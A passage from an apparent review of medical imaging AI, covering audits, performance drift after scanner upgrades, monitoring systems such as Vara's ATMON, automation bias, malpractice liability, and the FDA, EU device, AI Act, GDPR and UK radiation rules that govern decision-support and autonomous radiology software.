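When radiologists choose from a list, the log records a human choice for every order. If the hospital changes its knee protocols on Monday and the model's top suggestion is now out of date, radiologists will start picking other entries, and the log will show the change by Tuesday. When the system assigns the protocol itself, the log contains only the model's answer.

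*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging programs that the Mayo Clinic developed and runs, all with some human involvement. For three programs that outline organs or other structures, the clinic keeps the outlines that staff have corrected. The corrections show where a program fails, and developers can use them to train the next version.

Hospitals also check radiologists' work through discrepancy audits, which look for disagreements between readings. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that these audits are no longer available when no radiologist reports the X-ray.

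Checking the deferred cases can't reveal the model's confident mistakes, such as choosing a routine brain scan for a patient with jaw pain. The model defers when it is unsure, so those mistakes occur only among the automated cases.

The loss of feedback can also spoil the records used for later training. If a system assigns 69% of protocols automatically, as in Kalra and colleagues' simulation, 69% of the new records contain the model's own output. A model retrained on those records would learn the earlier model's mistakes as correct answers. A department should label automatic protocols in its records and exclude them from training unless someone has checked them.

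### Checking automatic decisions

The most direct remedy is a random audit. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has classed as normal. The selection has to be random because staff who choose the cases will tend to pick those that already look doubtful. Ideally, the audited images would appear on the ordinary worklist without a label, so radiologists don't expect them to be normal.

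Nash and colleagues also want radiologists to keep seeing normal X-rays so they don't lose their sense of what normal looks like. They propose that trainees report some of the AI's normal cases for practice. The same images could serve both purposes, although a trainee would probably miss more than a specialist.

In silent parallel reading, the software and a radiologist read the same cases, but the radiologist doesn't see the software's answers. The Royal College of Radiologists calls this "shadow mode" in its guidance for British hospitals, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), and suggests using it before a tool goes live. It provides an independent human answer for every case, but it saves no work, so a hospital can't continue it indefinitely. The hospital could resume it for a few weeks after a scanner upgrade.

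The guidance gives two ways to audit software that detects a collapsed lung. Staff can review the X-rays that the AI flagged, which is simpler, or compare the AI's results with the radiologists' reports and have an expert settle the differences. Neither method would find a miss by an autonomous system, because the system did not flag the missed cases and no radiologist reported on them. A hospital that automates normal reports has to pay for extra readings to make that comparison.

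Following patients to see what doctors diagnose later can reveal errors that an auditor would also miss. But it is slow, since British women have breast screening only every three years, and a later cancer is not always a screening error. In a Scottish study described below, radiologists had reviewed the earlier mammograms of 82 women whose cancers appeared between screenings. They could see no lesion in 56 cases, even in hindsight, and a clearly visible one in only three. Hospitals also collect staff reports of harm, but Nash and colleagues expect too few of these to rely on.

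When a system assigns protocols automatically, the technologist can catch an error before the scan. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, approved in 2026, recommends teaching technologists who work with a model about its purpose, the images it needs and quality checks. A technologist could ask every patient given an automatic protocol about implants, kidney disease and which side hurts, then compare the answers with the order.

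That check works only if the technologist doesn't assume that the software has already done it. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a hypothetical example. A technologist notices a brain haemorrhage on a child's CT scan but says nothing, expecting the triage software to alert the radiologist. The software is not designed for children, and the report comes several hours late.

### The arithmetic of an audit

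The earlier formula for conformal triage gives an upper 95% limit on the error rate after n random cases without an error. When n is large, the limit is about 3/n. The table shows how many error-free checks a department needs to rule out various error rates.

| Error | Rate to rule out | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong automatic protocol | 5% | 60 |
| Wrong automatic protocol | 1% | 300 |
| Serious miss on a chest X-ray (the rate at the five NHS sites) | 0.25% | 1,200 |
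| Missed cancer (the rate in the breast screening example) | 0.012% | 25,000 |

Six missed cancers among 50,000 mammograms reported as normal is a rate of 0.12 per 1,000. To rule out a higher rate, radiologists would have to read half of the mammograms that the software was supposed to spare them from reading, and find no missed cancers.

Even a good system would probably fail this test. If its true miss rate were exactly 0.012%, the chance of finding no cancers in 25,000 mammograms would be only 5%. At half that rate, the chance would be 22%. An audit that allowed for a few misses would fail fewer good systems, but it would have to be even larger.

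The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every cancer. In the Spanish trial of Transpara, a single radiologist would have found only about six of the 11 cancers that the software missed. At that detection rate, the department would need clean audits of about 46,000 of the 50,000 mammograms.

A 5% audit would be more affordable, but it would cover 2,500 mammograms a year and take ten years to reach 25,000. By then, the hospital would probably have replaced its scanners and updated the software, so the results would not describe any one system. If the miss rate rose tenfold, to 0.12%, about 60 women would have a cancer missed in a year, and that year's audit would probably include about three of them.

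Random audits therefore work well for checking protocols, where errors are fairly common and a few hundred cases can reveal a problem. When misses are rare but serious, audits can detect only a drastic failure, and only after it has affected many patients. A department that automates decisions where such misses can occur needs faster warning signs, even if they are less direct.

### Changes that have upset imaging software

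Drift is a change in a model's performance over time. The model may stay the same while the patients, scanners or image-processing software change.

The clearest example comes from breast screening in the Grampian region of Scotland. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial program called Mia on 55,916 past screening examinations. With the manufacturer's standard threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with 5.0% in routine practice. The manufacturer then set a new threshold using local cases, but the recall rate still jumped on a different date for each of four X-ray machines, matching the date of that machine's software upgrade.

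| Monthly recall rate | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The upgrade barely affected the human readers, so they would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the images. The researchers corrected for the upgrade by using a threshold of 0.2712 for images from before it and 0.4319 for images from after. The newer images included so few cancers that the manufacturer needed 35 extra cases to set the second threshold.

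The Royal College of Radiologists describes this as something that happened at a site using the AI, but the study was retrospective and no woman was recalled because of it. The college also attributes the recall rate of nearly 50% to the upgrade, but that rate came from using the standard threshold on the whole dataset.

The upgrade raised Mia's scores. In a system that reports low-scoring mammograms as normal, this would have sent more images to radiologists, who would soon have complained about the extra work. An upgrade that lowered the scores would be much more dangerous, because the system would report more mammograms from women with cancer as normal, and radiologists would notice only a lighter workload.

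Updates to the AI itself can cause similar problems. In another case in the college's guidance, a hospital compared two versions of a program that measures lung nodules. The versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of the scans. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up.

At the Mayo Clinic, two programs stopped running because images no longer reached them. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to an MRI series, so the program that maps nerve fibres no longer recognised it. Cook and colleagues noticed when the weekly number of runs fell to zero. A third program, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed on images from a new type of CT scanner because the files were too large. When it failed, specialists had to draw the outlines themselves, and the median time rose from 19 to 44 minutes.

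These failures were easy to detect because the programs produced no output. A program that keeps giving plausible but wrong answers is harder to catch. The published examples of this all come from settings where people still reviewed the images or the output. They show that drift happens, but not how often it would harm patients if the software acted alone.

### Vara's ATMON

The monitoring system behind Vara's certificate for autonomous breast screening is called ATMON, short for Autonomous-Triage Monitoring. According to Vara and AuntMinnieEurope, it works as follows:

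- It sets an operating point for each screening site and monitors it. An operating point is a threshold on the model's score, chosen for a particular balance between missed cancers and false alarms.
- It tracks changes in the mammography hardware, which could alter the images and make the threshold unsuitable.
- It monitors the health of the system and daily performance signals.
- It watches the site's cancer detection and recall rates.
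- If the signals move outside defined limits, it returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) adds that ATMON can make this switch automatically. A site therefore doesn't have to wait for a manager to notice a warning and act on it.

Vara says it has tracked every clinical case since 2019, but its announcement gives neither the limits nor the number of correct and false alarms. The company supplies both the AI and the system that monitors it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that some health professionals worry about manufacturers "marking their own homework" and calls for a national monitoring system that would alert hospitals to problems found elsewhere.

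There is little independent evidence on how Vara's autonomous triage performs in live use. RT Medical, a company that also writes about imaging software, says no peer-reviewed study has yet evaluated it. PRAIM doesn't provide that evidence because radiologists read every mammogram, and Vara funded the study, according to MedTech Dive.

#### What daily signals can detect

There is better evidence that the general approach can work. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, tested a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart on mammograms from a public dataset. Such a chart adds up small daily deviations until they are too large to be chance. To detect a rise in the share of images that the AI classes as normal, it calculates:

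Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is the share on day t, μ is the expected share, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when the total S reaches a chosen limit. Suppose the allowance is 0.75 standard deviations and the limit is 3. If the share rises by 1.5 standard deviations, the total grows by about 0.75 a day and reaches the limit in four days. A second total can detect a fall in the same way.

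In Prathapan and colleagues' test, the chart detected a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in an average of five days, with false alarms about 293 days apart. It does not require cancer diagnoses, so monitoring can start long before biopsy results arrive.

But a shift of that size is large. At a site that screens 40 women a day and normally clears half of them, one standard deviation of the daily share cleared is about eight percentage points, so the share would have to rise from 50% to about 62%. If 0.6% of the women have cancer, the share would rise by at most 0.6 points even if the software started clearing all of them. Monitoring the daily share can therefore reveal a change in the images, but it would miss a loss of the ability to recognise cancer.

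This also limits what a company can conclude when its software flags a stable share of scans. DeepHealth reports that theproportion of mammograms its software classed as suspicious hardly changed over a year, and takes this as a sign of no significant drift. The result makes a problem like the one in Scotland unlikely, but the software could still have become worse at finding cancers.

Cancer detection rates measure the right thing, but too slowly. The same site would find about five cancers a month, and chance could produce anything from one to ten. If the software began to miss one cancer in ten, the yearly total would fall from about 58 to 52, which is within ordinary variation. Pooling many sites would help if they all had the same problem, but a fault in one machine would not show in the average.

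Tracking hardware is probably the most useful of ATMON's checks, because a site can learn about an upgrade on the day it happens and stop automatic reporting before the software clears any of the new images. If an alarm comes later, returning to full reading protects only the women screened from then on, so radiologists should also read the mammograms cleared since the change. A site that has relied on automation for years may no longer have enough radiologists to do this.

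### Why acceptance rates can mislead

In decision-support mode, a department can count how often clinicians accept the model's suggestions. The American College of Radiology recommends tracking overrides to find users who need training and models that perform poorly. But a high acceptance rate may mean that the model is good, that clinicians have stopped checking it, or both.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 suggestions and 50 of them are wrong. The table compares three invented radiologists.

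| Radiologist | Acceptance rate | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 40 wrong suggestions and 10 right ones | 95% | 10 |
| Rejects 50 suggestions at random | 95% | about 48 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 50 |

The first two have the same acceptance rate, but only the first provides useful oversight. The hospital records of alerts for lung clots had the same limitation.

Users sometimes accept a model's result by accident. At the Mayo Clinic, Cook and colleagues noticed an unusual rise in responses to a program that measures body composition. A new user had been responding to its results by mistake while looking for those of a kidney stone program.

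Fear of a lawsuit can also raise the acceptance rate. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes the radiology researcher Grayson Baird, who says radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". A radiologist who thinks an alert is false may accept it anyway and order another test.

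A low acceptance rate is more informative than a high one. In DI Europe's *AI after deployment* (2026), Hugh Harvey, who runs a medical software consultancy, says that if every radiologist in a department consistently disagrees with the AI, there is a problem with the AI. When disagreement is rare, a department needs cases with independently established answers to find out whether oversight works. It can then measure how often clinicians reject wrong suggestions and how often they reject right ones. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends letting staff practise overriding incorrect results away from patient care, and these exercises could provide the measurements.

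### Who answers for an error

#### When a clinician decides

In decision-support mode, responsibility falls mainly on the clinician. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that most legal experts see the AI as a tool and the professional as responsible for the final decision. Fergus Gleeson, a radiologist at Oxford, said at a European congress that if doctors act on an algorithm and something goes wrong, they will be responsible, not the company that developed it (*Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?*, AuntMinnieEurope, 2026).

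Radiologists have been less certain about who should be responsible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Jurors may judge a radiologist differently depending on what the AI found. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Baird and colleagues asked 652 people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 to judge one who had missed a cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

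| Role of AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned that 1% of its negative results were wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned that 50% of its positive results were wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the problem. Learning the AI's error rate made them more lenient, especially in the brain bleed case. A department that audits its software would have its own error rate to present in court. Without an audit, it might have to rely on the manufacturer's figure.

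The order of reading also mattered in a later experiment with 282 mock jurors, described by Penn State. In the case they considered, AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist saw none. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. The extra reading might protect the radiologist, but it takes time that the AI was meant to save.

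The preference for following AI may extend to countries where juries don't decide these cases. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people in the United States and Germany to judge a fictional doctor whose cancer patient was harmed. German courts rely heavily on medical experts, so the study included 248 German physicians. When the AI recommended the standard chemotherapy dose, the physicians rated accepting its advice as more reasonable than rejecting it (6.03 against 5.31 on a seven-point scale). When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the difference could be due to chance. The scenario did not involve radiology, but the results suggest that judges in both systems may penalise a doctor for rejecting conventional advice from AI.

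#### When the system acts alone

If no clinician saw the case, there may be no individual decision to judge. Nash and colleagues note that manufacturers' instructions usually make the healthcare professional responsible for every decision, a rule that is hard to apply to a report no professional has read. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital that chose to use the software.

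The Royal College of Radiologists says there is little case law on failures of healthcare AI and wants a national discussion about liability. The options it lists include liability shared between the manufacturer and either the hospital or the government, and sole liability for the manufacturer when its software acts autonomously. Some of its members think clinicians will always bear part of the responsibility, but the college says it is unclear what that would mean in practice.

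The mammography upgrade in Scotland shows why it could be hard to assign responsibility for a missed cancer. Suppose a similar upgrade lowered an autonomous system's scores, and the software then reported a mammogram showing cancer as normal. The AI company supplied the threshold, the scanner company changed the images, and the hospital installed the upgrade. Each could argue that another should have checked whether the threshold still suited the new images, and the radiologists could say that they never saw the mammogram.

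Professional guidance gives the hospital duties that could matter in such a dispute. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends making one person responsible for monitoring and checking performance after every change to the AI or the scanners. The American College of Radiology recommends that a group including at least one physician oversee each model from selection to retirement, and that the hospital keep a record of software versions, local tests and monitoring data.

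The American guidance states that it does not set a legal standard of care, but it also cites an Arizona court opinion that such guidelines can help determine that standard. The guidance could therefore be used against a hospital that let a system act alone without monitoring it, even though no law made the guidance compulsory.

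## What the law requires of lists, single answers and automatic decisions

In the United States, a developer can sometimes keep software out of medical device regulation by having it give clinicians a list of options, but only if the software never analyses an image. European device law has no similar exception for lists, and hospitals there must also follow rules on AI, personal data and radiation.

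### The four US criteria

In December 2016, Congress changed the legal definition of a medical device to exclude some software that supports clinical decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration interprets this exclusion in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but it tells developers which products the agency intends to regulate. To escape regulation, software has to meet all four criteria:

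| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Images and signals | The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern such as a heart trace |
| Medical information | It displays, analyses or prints information about the patient, or general information such as guidelines |
| Recommendations | It supports or advises a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment |
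| Independent review | It lets the professional check the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely mainly on the software |

Software fails the image criterion even if it only measures or enhances a scan. But written findings from a scan count as medical information, including a radiologist's statement that a breast lesion is in BI-RADS category 4 or a count of the marks made by detection software. A program that analyzes the radiologist's report can therefore be exempt from regulation even though a program that analyzes the same patient's scan can't.

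A list of options, ranked or not, meets the recommendation criterion if the developer does not intend it to replace or direct the professional's judgment. The FDA counts technologists as health professionals, so the list could go to the person running the scanner. Software that advises patients directly is a device.

The review criterion is harder to meet. The FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should tell the user when information about the patient is missing. In one of the agency's examples, software reads a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the doctor has plenty of time to decide. The FDA still considers the software a device, because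 the doctor can't tell which information it used, which variables mattered most, or whether the training cases resembled the patient.

### A single recommendation

Before 2026, software had to offer more than one recommendation, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley. The requirement gave developers a reason to add a second option even when only one made sense.

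The FDA now exercises enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device rules. Cooley describes such software as potentially "non-device", but under the guidance it still fails the recommendation criterion, so it remains a device. The FDA could change its enforcement policy without a new law.

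It is not clear how strictly the FDA will apply the condition. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic, although several antibiotics often suit the same infection. Another is software that assigns a patient with chronic back pain to either conservative treatment or a spine surgeon. The guidance does not explain whether a developer must show that every alternative would be inappropriate for each patient.

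In Buckley and colleagues' study, at least 12% of patients had two equally suitable protocols. On a strict reading, a tool that always suggested a single protocol would fall outside the policy for those patients. It would be legally safer for a tool to show one protocol when the order is clear and several when it is not. The FDA describes similar software for diagnosis, which usually lists several possibilities but gives only one when the alternatives are highly improbable.

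Cooley also points out that the new guidance no longer strictly rules out risk scores. One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test. The change may help developers who want to show a probability beside each protocol in a list, although none of the FDA's examples involves such a list.

### Urgent decisions

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA excluded software for time-critical decisions under the recommendation criterion. It now considers urgency under the review criterion, as Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in their presentation for the agency, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The FDA published the new guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January to remove leftover references to urgency from the section on recommendations.

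The change makes little practical difference, because software still has to meet both criteria. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry can't check the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the agency supports its concern with only a 2004 aeronautics paper. The mammography experiments described earlier are better evidence that the bias affects radiologists, but they did not test whether urgency makes it worse.

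Two of the FDA's examples are programs that use a radiologist's report to guide the care of stroke patients. One uses the radiologist's score from a head CT to decide whether the doctor should start a drug. The other uses the radiologist's findings to decide whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. Neither program analyses the image, but the FDA regards both as devices because they give specific instructions in an emergency.

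The FDA sets no general time limit. Software that predicts heart trouble at some point in the future can qualify for enforcement discretion, but software that predicts it within 24 hours cannot. By analogy, a list of protocols might escape regulation when a radiologist uses it for a knee MRI scheduled for next week, but fail the review criterion when the patient has a suspected stroke. A developer could limit the intended use to non-urgent outpatient orders.

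### The criteria applied to three radiology tools

The first two rows of this table are inferences because none of the FDA's examples involves choosing a scan protocol. The FDA has settled the question in the third row.

| Tool | Images and signals | Recommendations | Independent review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-three protocol list from the order text | Meets | Probably meets | Depends on the explanation and the urgency | Probably not a device if the radiologist can check the basis |
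| Automatic protocol from the same text | Meets | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably a device |
| Ranked diagnoses from the image | Fails | Meets | Assumed to meet | Device |

#### A list of protocols

The closest official example is software that uses a patient's symptoms to produce a prioritised list of diagnostic tests. The FDA does not treat such software as a device if it also meets the review criterion. A protocol list goes further by advising how to perform the test, but the radiologist still chooses.

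Showing three protocol names would probably not meet the review criterion. A nearest-neighbour model, one of the three kinds that Kalra and colleagues tested, could display the past orders it matched. Reiner and colleagues' system could show the passages it retrieved from the hospital's guidelines. A neural network like Nencka and colleagues' would need an added way to show which words in the order affected the ranking. Each system should also warn the radiologist about missing information, such as the side of the body or a kidney test result.

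#### Automatic assignment

When the system assigns the protocol itself, no professional receives a recommendation before the choice takes effect. The FDA's enforcement discretion probably doesn't cover such a system, because the agency describes it as a policy for software whose advice a professional considers, reviews or finalises. The same reasoning would apply to a system that follows written rules, since the criteria depend on what the software does, not on whether it learned from data.

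A developer could argue that the technologist reviews the protocol before the scan. That argument would be convincing only if the technologist saw the reasons for the choice and had the time and authority to change it. In that case, the tool would be in decision-support mode with a single suggestion.

The law separately excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, as Faruq and Deoras note, and one could argue that assigning protocols is administrative work. The exclusion seems reasonable for booking a scanner, but not for deciding whether a patient with kidney disease gets contrast.

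A system that combines both modes could be partly regulated. The FDA recognises that a product can contain both device and non-device functions, and has a separate policy for assessing the device functions. If the inferences in the table are right, a regulated function would handle orders above the confidence threshold and an unregulated one would handle orders below it, even though the same model had scored them all.

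#### Ranked diagnoses

The FDA treats software that lists possible diagnoses from the appearance of an abnormality in an image as a device, however many diagnoses it lists. The FDA does not object to the list itself, but the software is a device because it analyses an image.

In the brain MRI studies described earlier, some language models worked from a reader's written description of the scan. The FDA's policy of enforcement discretion covers software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, if a professional reviews the summary. A language model that lists diagnoses from a written description might therefore avoid regulation, while one that reads the scan directly could not. That does not make the text-based tool safer, because its accuracy depends on how well the reader describes the scan.

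### Image software that the FDA regulates

The FDA puts detection aids, diagnosis aids, aids that do both, and triage tools in Class II, the middle of its three risk classes. To sell a new product of one of these types, a company normally has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA then clears it for a stated use.

None of the four types allows the software to report alone. The FDA does not appear to have authorised any radiology product to issue reports on images that no clinician has read. A company that wanted to sell such a product would need authorisation for that use, and clearance as a triage tool would not be enough.

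Software that drafts a report falls under the policy of enforcement discretion if it only summarises findings that a radiologist has already made. If it also analyses the image to produce those findings, the FDA regards it as a device. Aidoc's software for drafting chest X-ray reports, which received a breakthrough designation in June 2026, analyses the image and so counts as a device.

A breakthrough designation gives a company more contact with FDA reviewers and priority review. The FDA grants it because a product looks promising, before deciding whether the evidence is good enough to allow its sale. Even if the FDA later clears software to draft reports for radiologists to check, that clearance would not allow a hospital to send out drafts that no radiologist has read.

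### Class IIb in Europe

A company needs a CE mark to sell a medical device in the European Union. The EU's device regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It moves up to Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess products in all these classes.

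Class IIb therefore indicates how serious an error could be, and a tool that only advises radiologists can also belong to it. Oxipit received the first Class IIb certificate for software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself, according to Nash and colleagues. Vara also has a Class IIb certificate, for clearing screening mammograms. Both products may work without a radiologist because their certificates cover that intended purpose. A hospital should check the intended purpose of any Class IIb product before using it in automation mode.

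The device regulation has no equivalent of the American exception for lists. A top-three protocol list that is exempt from regulation in the United States would probably be at least Class IIa in Europe, because it gives a radiologist information for a diagnostic decision about a particular patient. This classification is an inference from the general rule.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this includes the vast majority of such devices. Only some of the lowest-risk products, which companies can certify themselves, may fall outside the rule.

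The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on human oversight. A company has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The amount of oversight depends on the risks, the context and how independently the system acts. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it is not working properly
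- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every case. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, it normally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Legislators wrote no similar rule for medical devices, which suggests that autonomous reporting can comply with the article.

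How it would comply is less clear. A supervisor who sees only daily totals can stop the system but can't reverse a wrong report on one woman. Nash and colleagues propose letting clinicians request a radiologist's review of an X-ray that the AI has reported, which would provide a way to reverse a report when a clinician suspects a mistake. Automatic monitoring such as Vara's ATMON could help show when to stop a system, but the article refers to oversight by people, so somebody would still need the authority to act on the signals.

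In decision-support mode, clinicians can easily override a suggestion, and the main concern is automation bias. The article mentions this risk particularly for systems that provide recommendations, but it requires only that people be able to remain aware of the bias. It sets no limit on how often they may accept wrong suggestions.

#### The delay to 2028

These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons include delays in writing the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management, according to an updated version of the European Parliament's *AI Act*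 (2025).

The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit some requirements, including Article 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the limits. Taylor Wessing adds that a separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI, so the rules that apply in 2028 may differ from the current text.

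A company that has sold at least one unit of a model before August 2028 can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Companies and users have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems intended for public authorities into compliance, even if the design stays the same. A private clinic might therefore be able to use an older autonomous system indefinitely, while a public hospital might not. That depends partly on whether the hospital counts as a public authority and whether retraining the model or changing its thresholds counts as a significant change.

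### Automatic decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right applies whether or not a medical device makes the decision. The regulation's introduction gives two examples, which the EU's top court quotes in its judgment on the article (CJEU, 2023): automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement.

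van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, considers how the article might protect patients. She describes a partly automated system that classifies images and shows a health professional only the borderline ones. Autonomous chest X-ray reporting is narrower, because the software settles only the images it classes as normal, but it too decides some cases without a person. Article 22 could therefore apply to a patient whose X-ray the software reports, but not to the next patient, whose X-ray goes to a radiologist.

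The decision must also have a significant effect. Nash and colleagues give a clinical diagnosis as an example, and a normal report can end the search for a disease. Choosing between two similar sets of knee MRI sequences probably has too little effect to qualify, but withholding contrast from a patient who needs it to reveal a tumour might. No court ruling appears to settle any of these cases.

#### Suggestions that count as decisions

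Using a model only for decision support does not necessarily avoid Article 22. The court's judgment concerned Schufa, a German agency that supplies credit scores to banks. The bank made the final decision on a loan, but the court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision when the bank relied heavily on it.

*Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, extends this reasoning to medical software, such as AI that identifies patients suitable for a study. According to the commissioner, the person who makes the final decision needs enough expertise and time to question the suggestion and, if necessary, override it. This is the view of one German regulator, and a court might not apply the judgment to radiology in the same way.

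If courts did follow it, a radiologist who routinely signed reports without looking at the images would not provide meaningful human involvement. A list makes the clinician choose, which may help show that the software did not decide alone. But if the radiologist always accepted the first protocol, the list would offer little more protection than a single suggestion.

#### Consent and opting out

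Nash and colleagues describe Article 22 as a right to opt out and suggest building an opt-out into autonomous reporting. The European court interprets the article more strictly, as a ban with exceptions, so a patient does not have to object first. For decisions based on health data, the exceptions are explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both require safeguards for the patient. If autonomous reporting falls under the article, a breast screening programme would have to ask each woman for consent or rely on such a law.

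The practical effect could be large. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI. People who dislike autonomous AI might still accept it for a faster result, so the survey does not show how many would refuse. A hospital would need enough radiologists to read the images of everyone who refused.

Patients have few other legal ways to insist on a human reader. Van Kolfschooten notes that existing patients' rights let them refuse a procedure but don't guarantee an alternative without AI. The AI Act's right to an explanation doesn't cover decisions made with medical devices.

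Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with rules that are looser for most personal data. They still restrict significant automated decisions based on health data, including those in radiology.

### Who may evaluate an X-ray in the UK

British hospitals must also comply with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, known as IR(ME)R. Every examination that uses ionising radiation must have an identified referrer, practitioner and operator. The referrer requests the examination, the practitioner decides whether the exposure is justified, and operators do the practical work, including evaluating the images.

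Nash and colleagues conclude that autonomous reporting is currently illegal in the UK because a human operator must sign the final report. A European certificate for autonomous use does not change this. The software could still sort the X-rays or prepare a normal report, but a person would have to evaluate the image and take responsibility for the result.

The regulations also require a report to be a recorded clinical evaluation that covers the outcome of the examination and its implications, so a label of "normal" is not enough. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may still need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray shows nothing abnormal. Software that analyses only the image can be right about the X-ray and still leave out that advice. Nash and colleagues want regulators, professional bodies and patients to agree on what would have to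 change before the UK allows such software to report alone.

The rules for assigning protocols depend on the type of scan. MRI and ultrasound don't use ionising radiation, so IR(ME)R would not prevent a system from assigning an MRI protocol automatically. A CT protocol affects the patient's radiation dose, so the practitioner and operator would probably remain responsible for it even if software made the choice. This is an inference, because Nash and colleagues discuss only reporting. The question doesn't arise in the Sandwell and West Birmingham pilot, in which an AI agent assesses referrals, because the pilot covers ultrasound and MRI.
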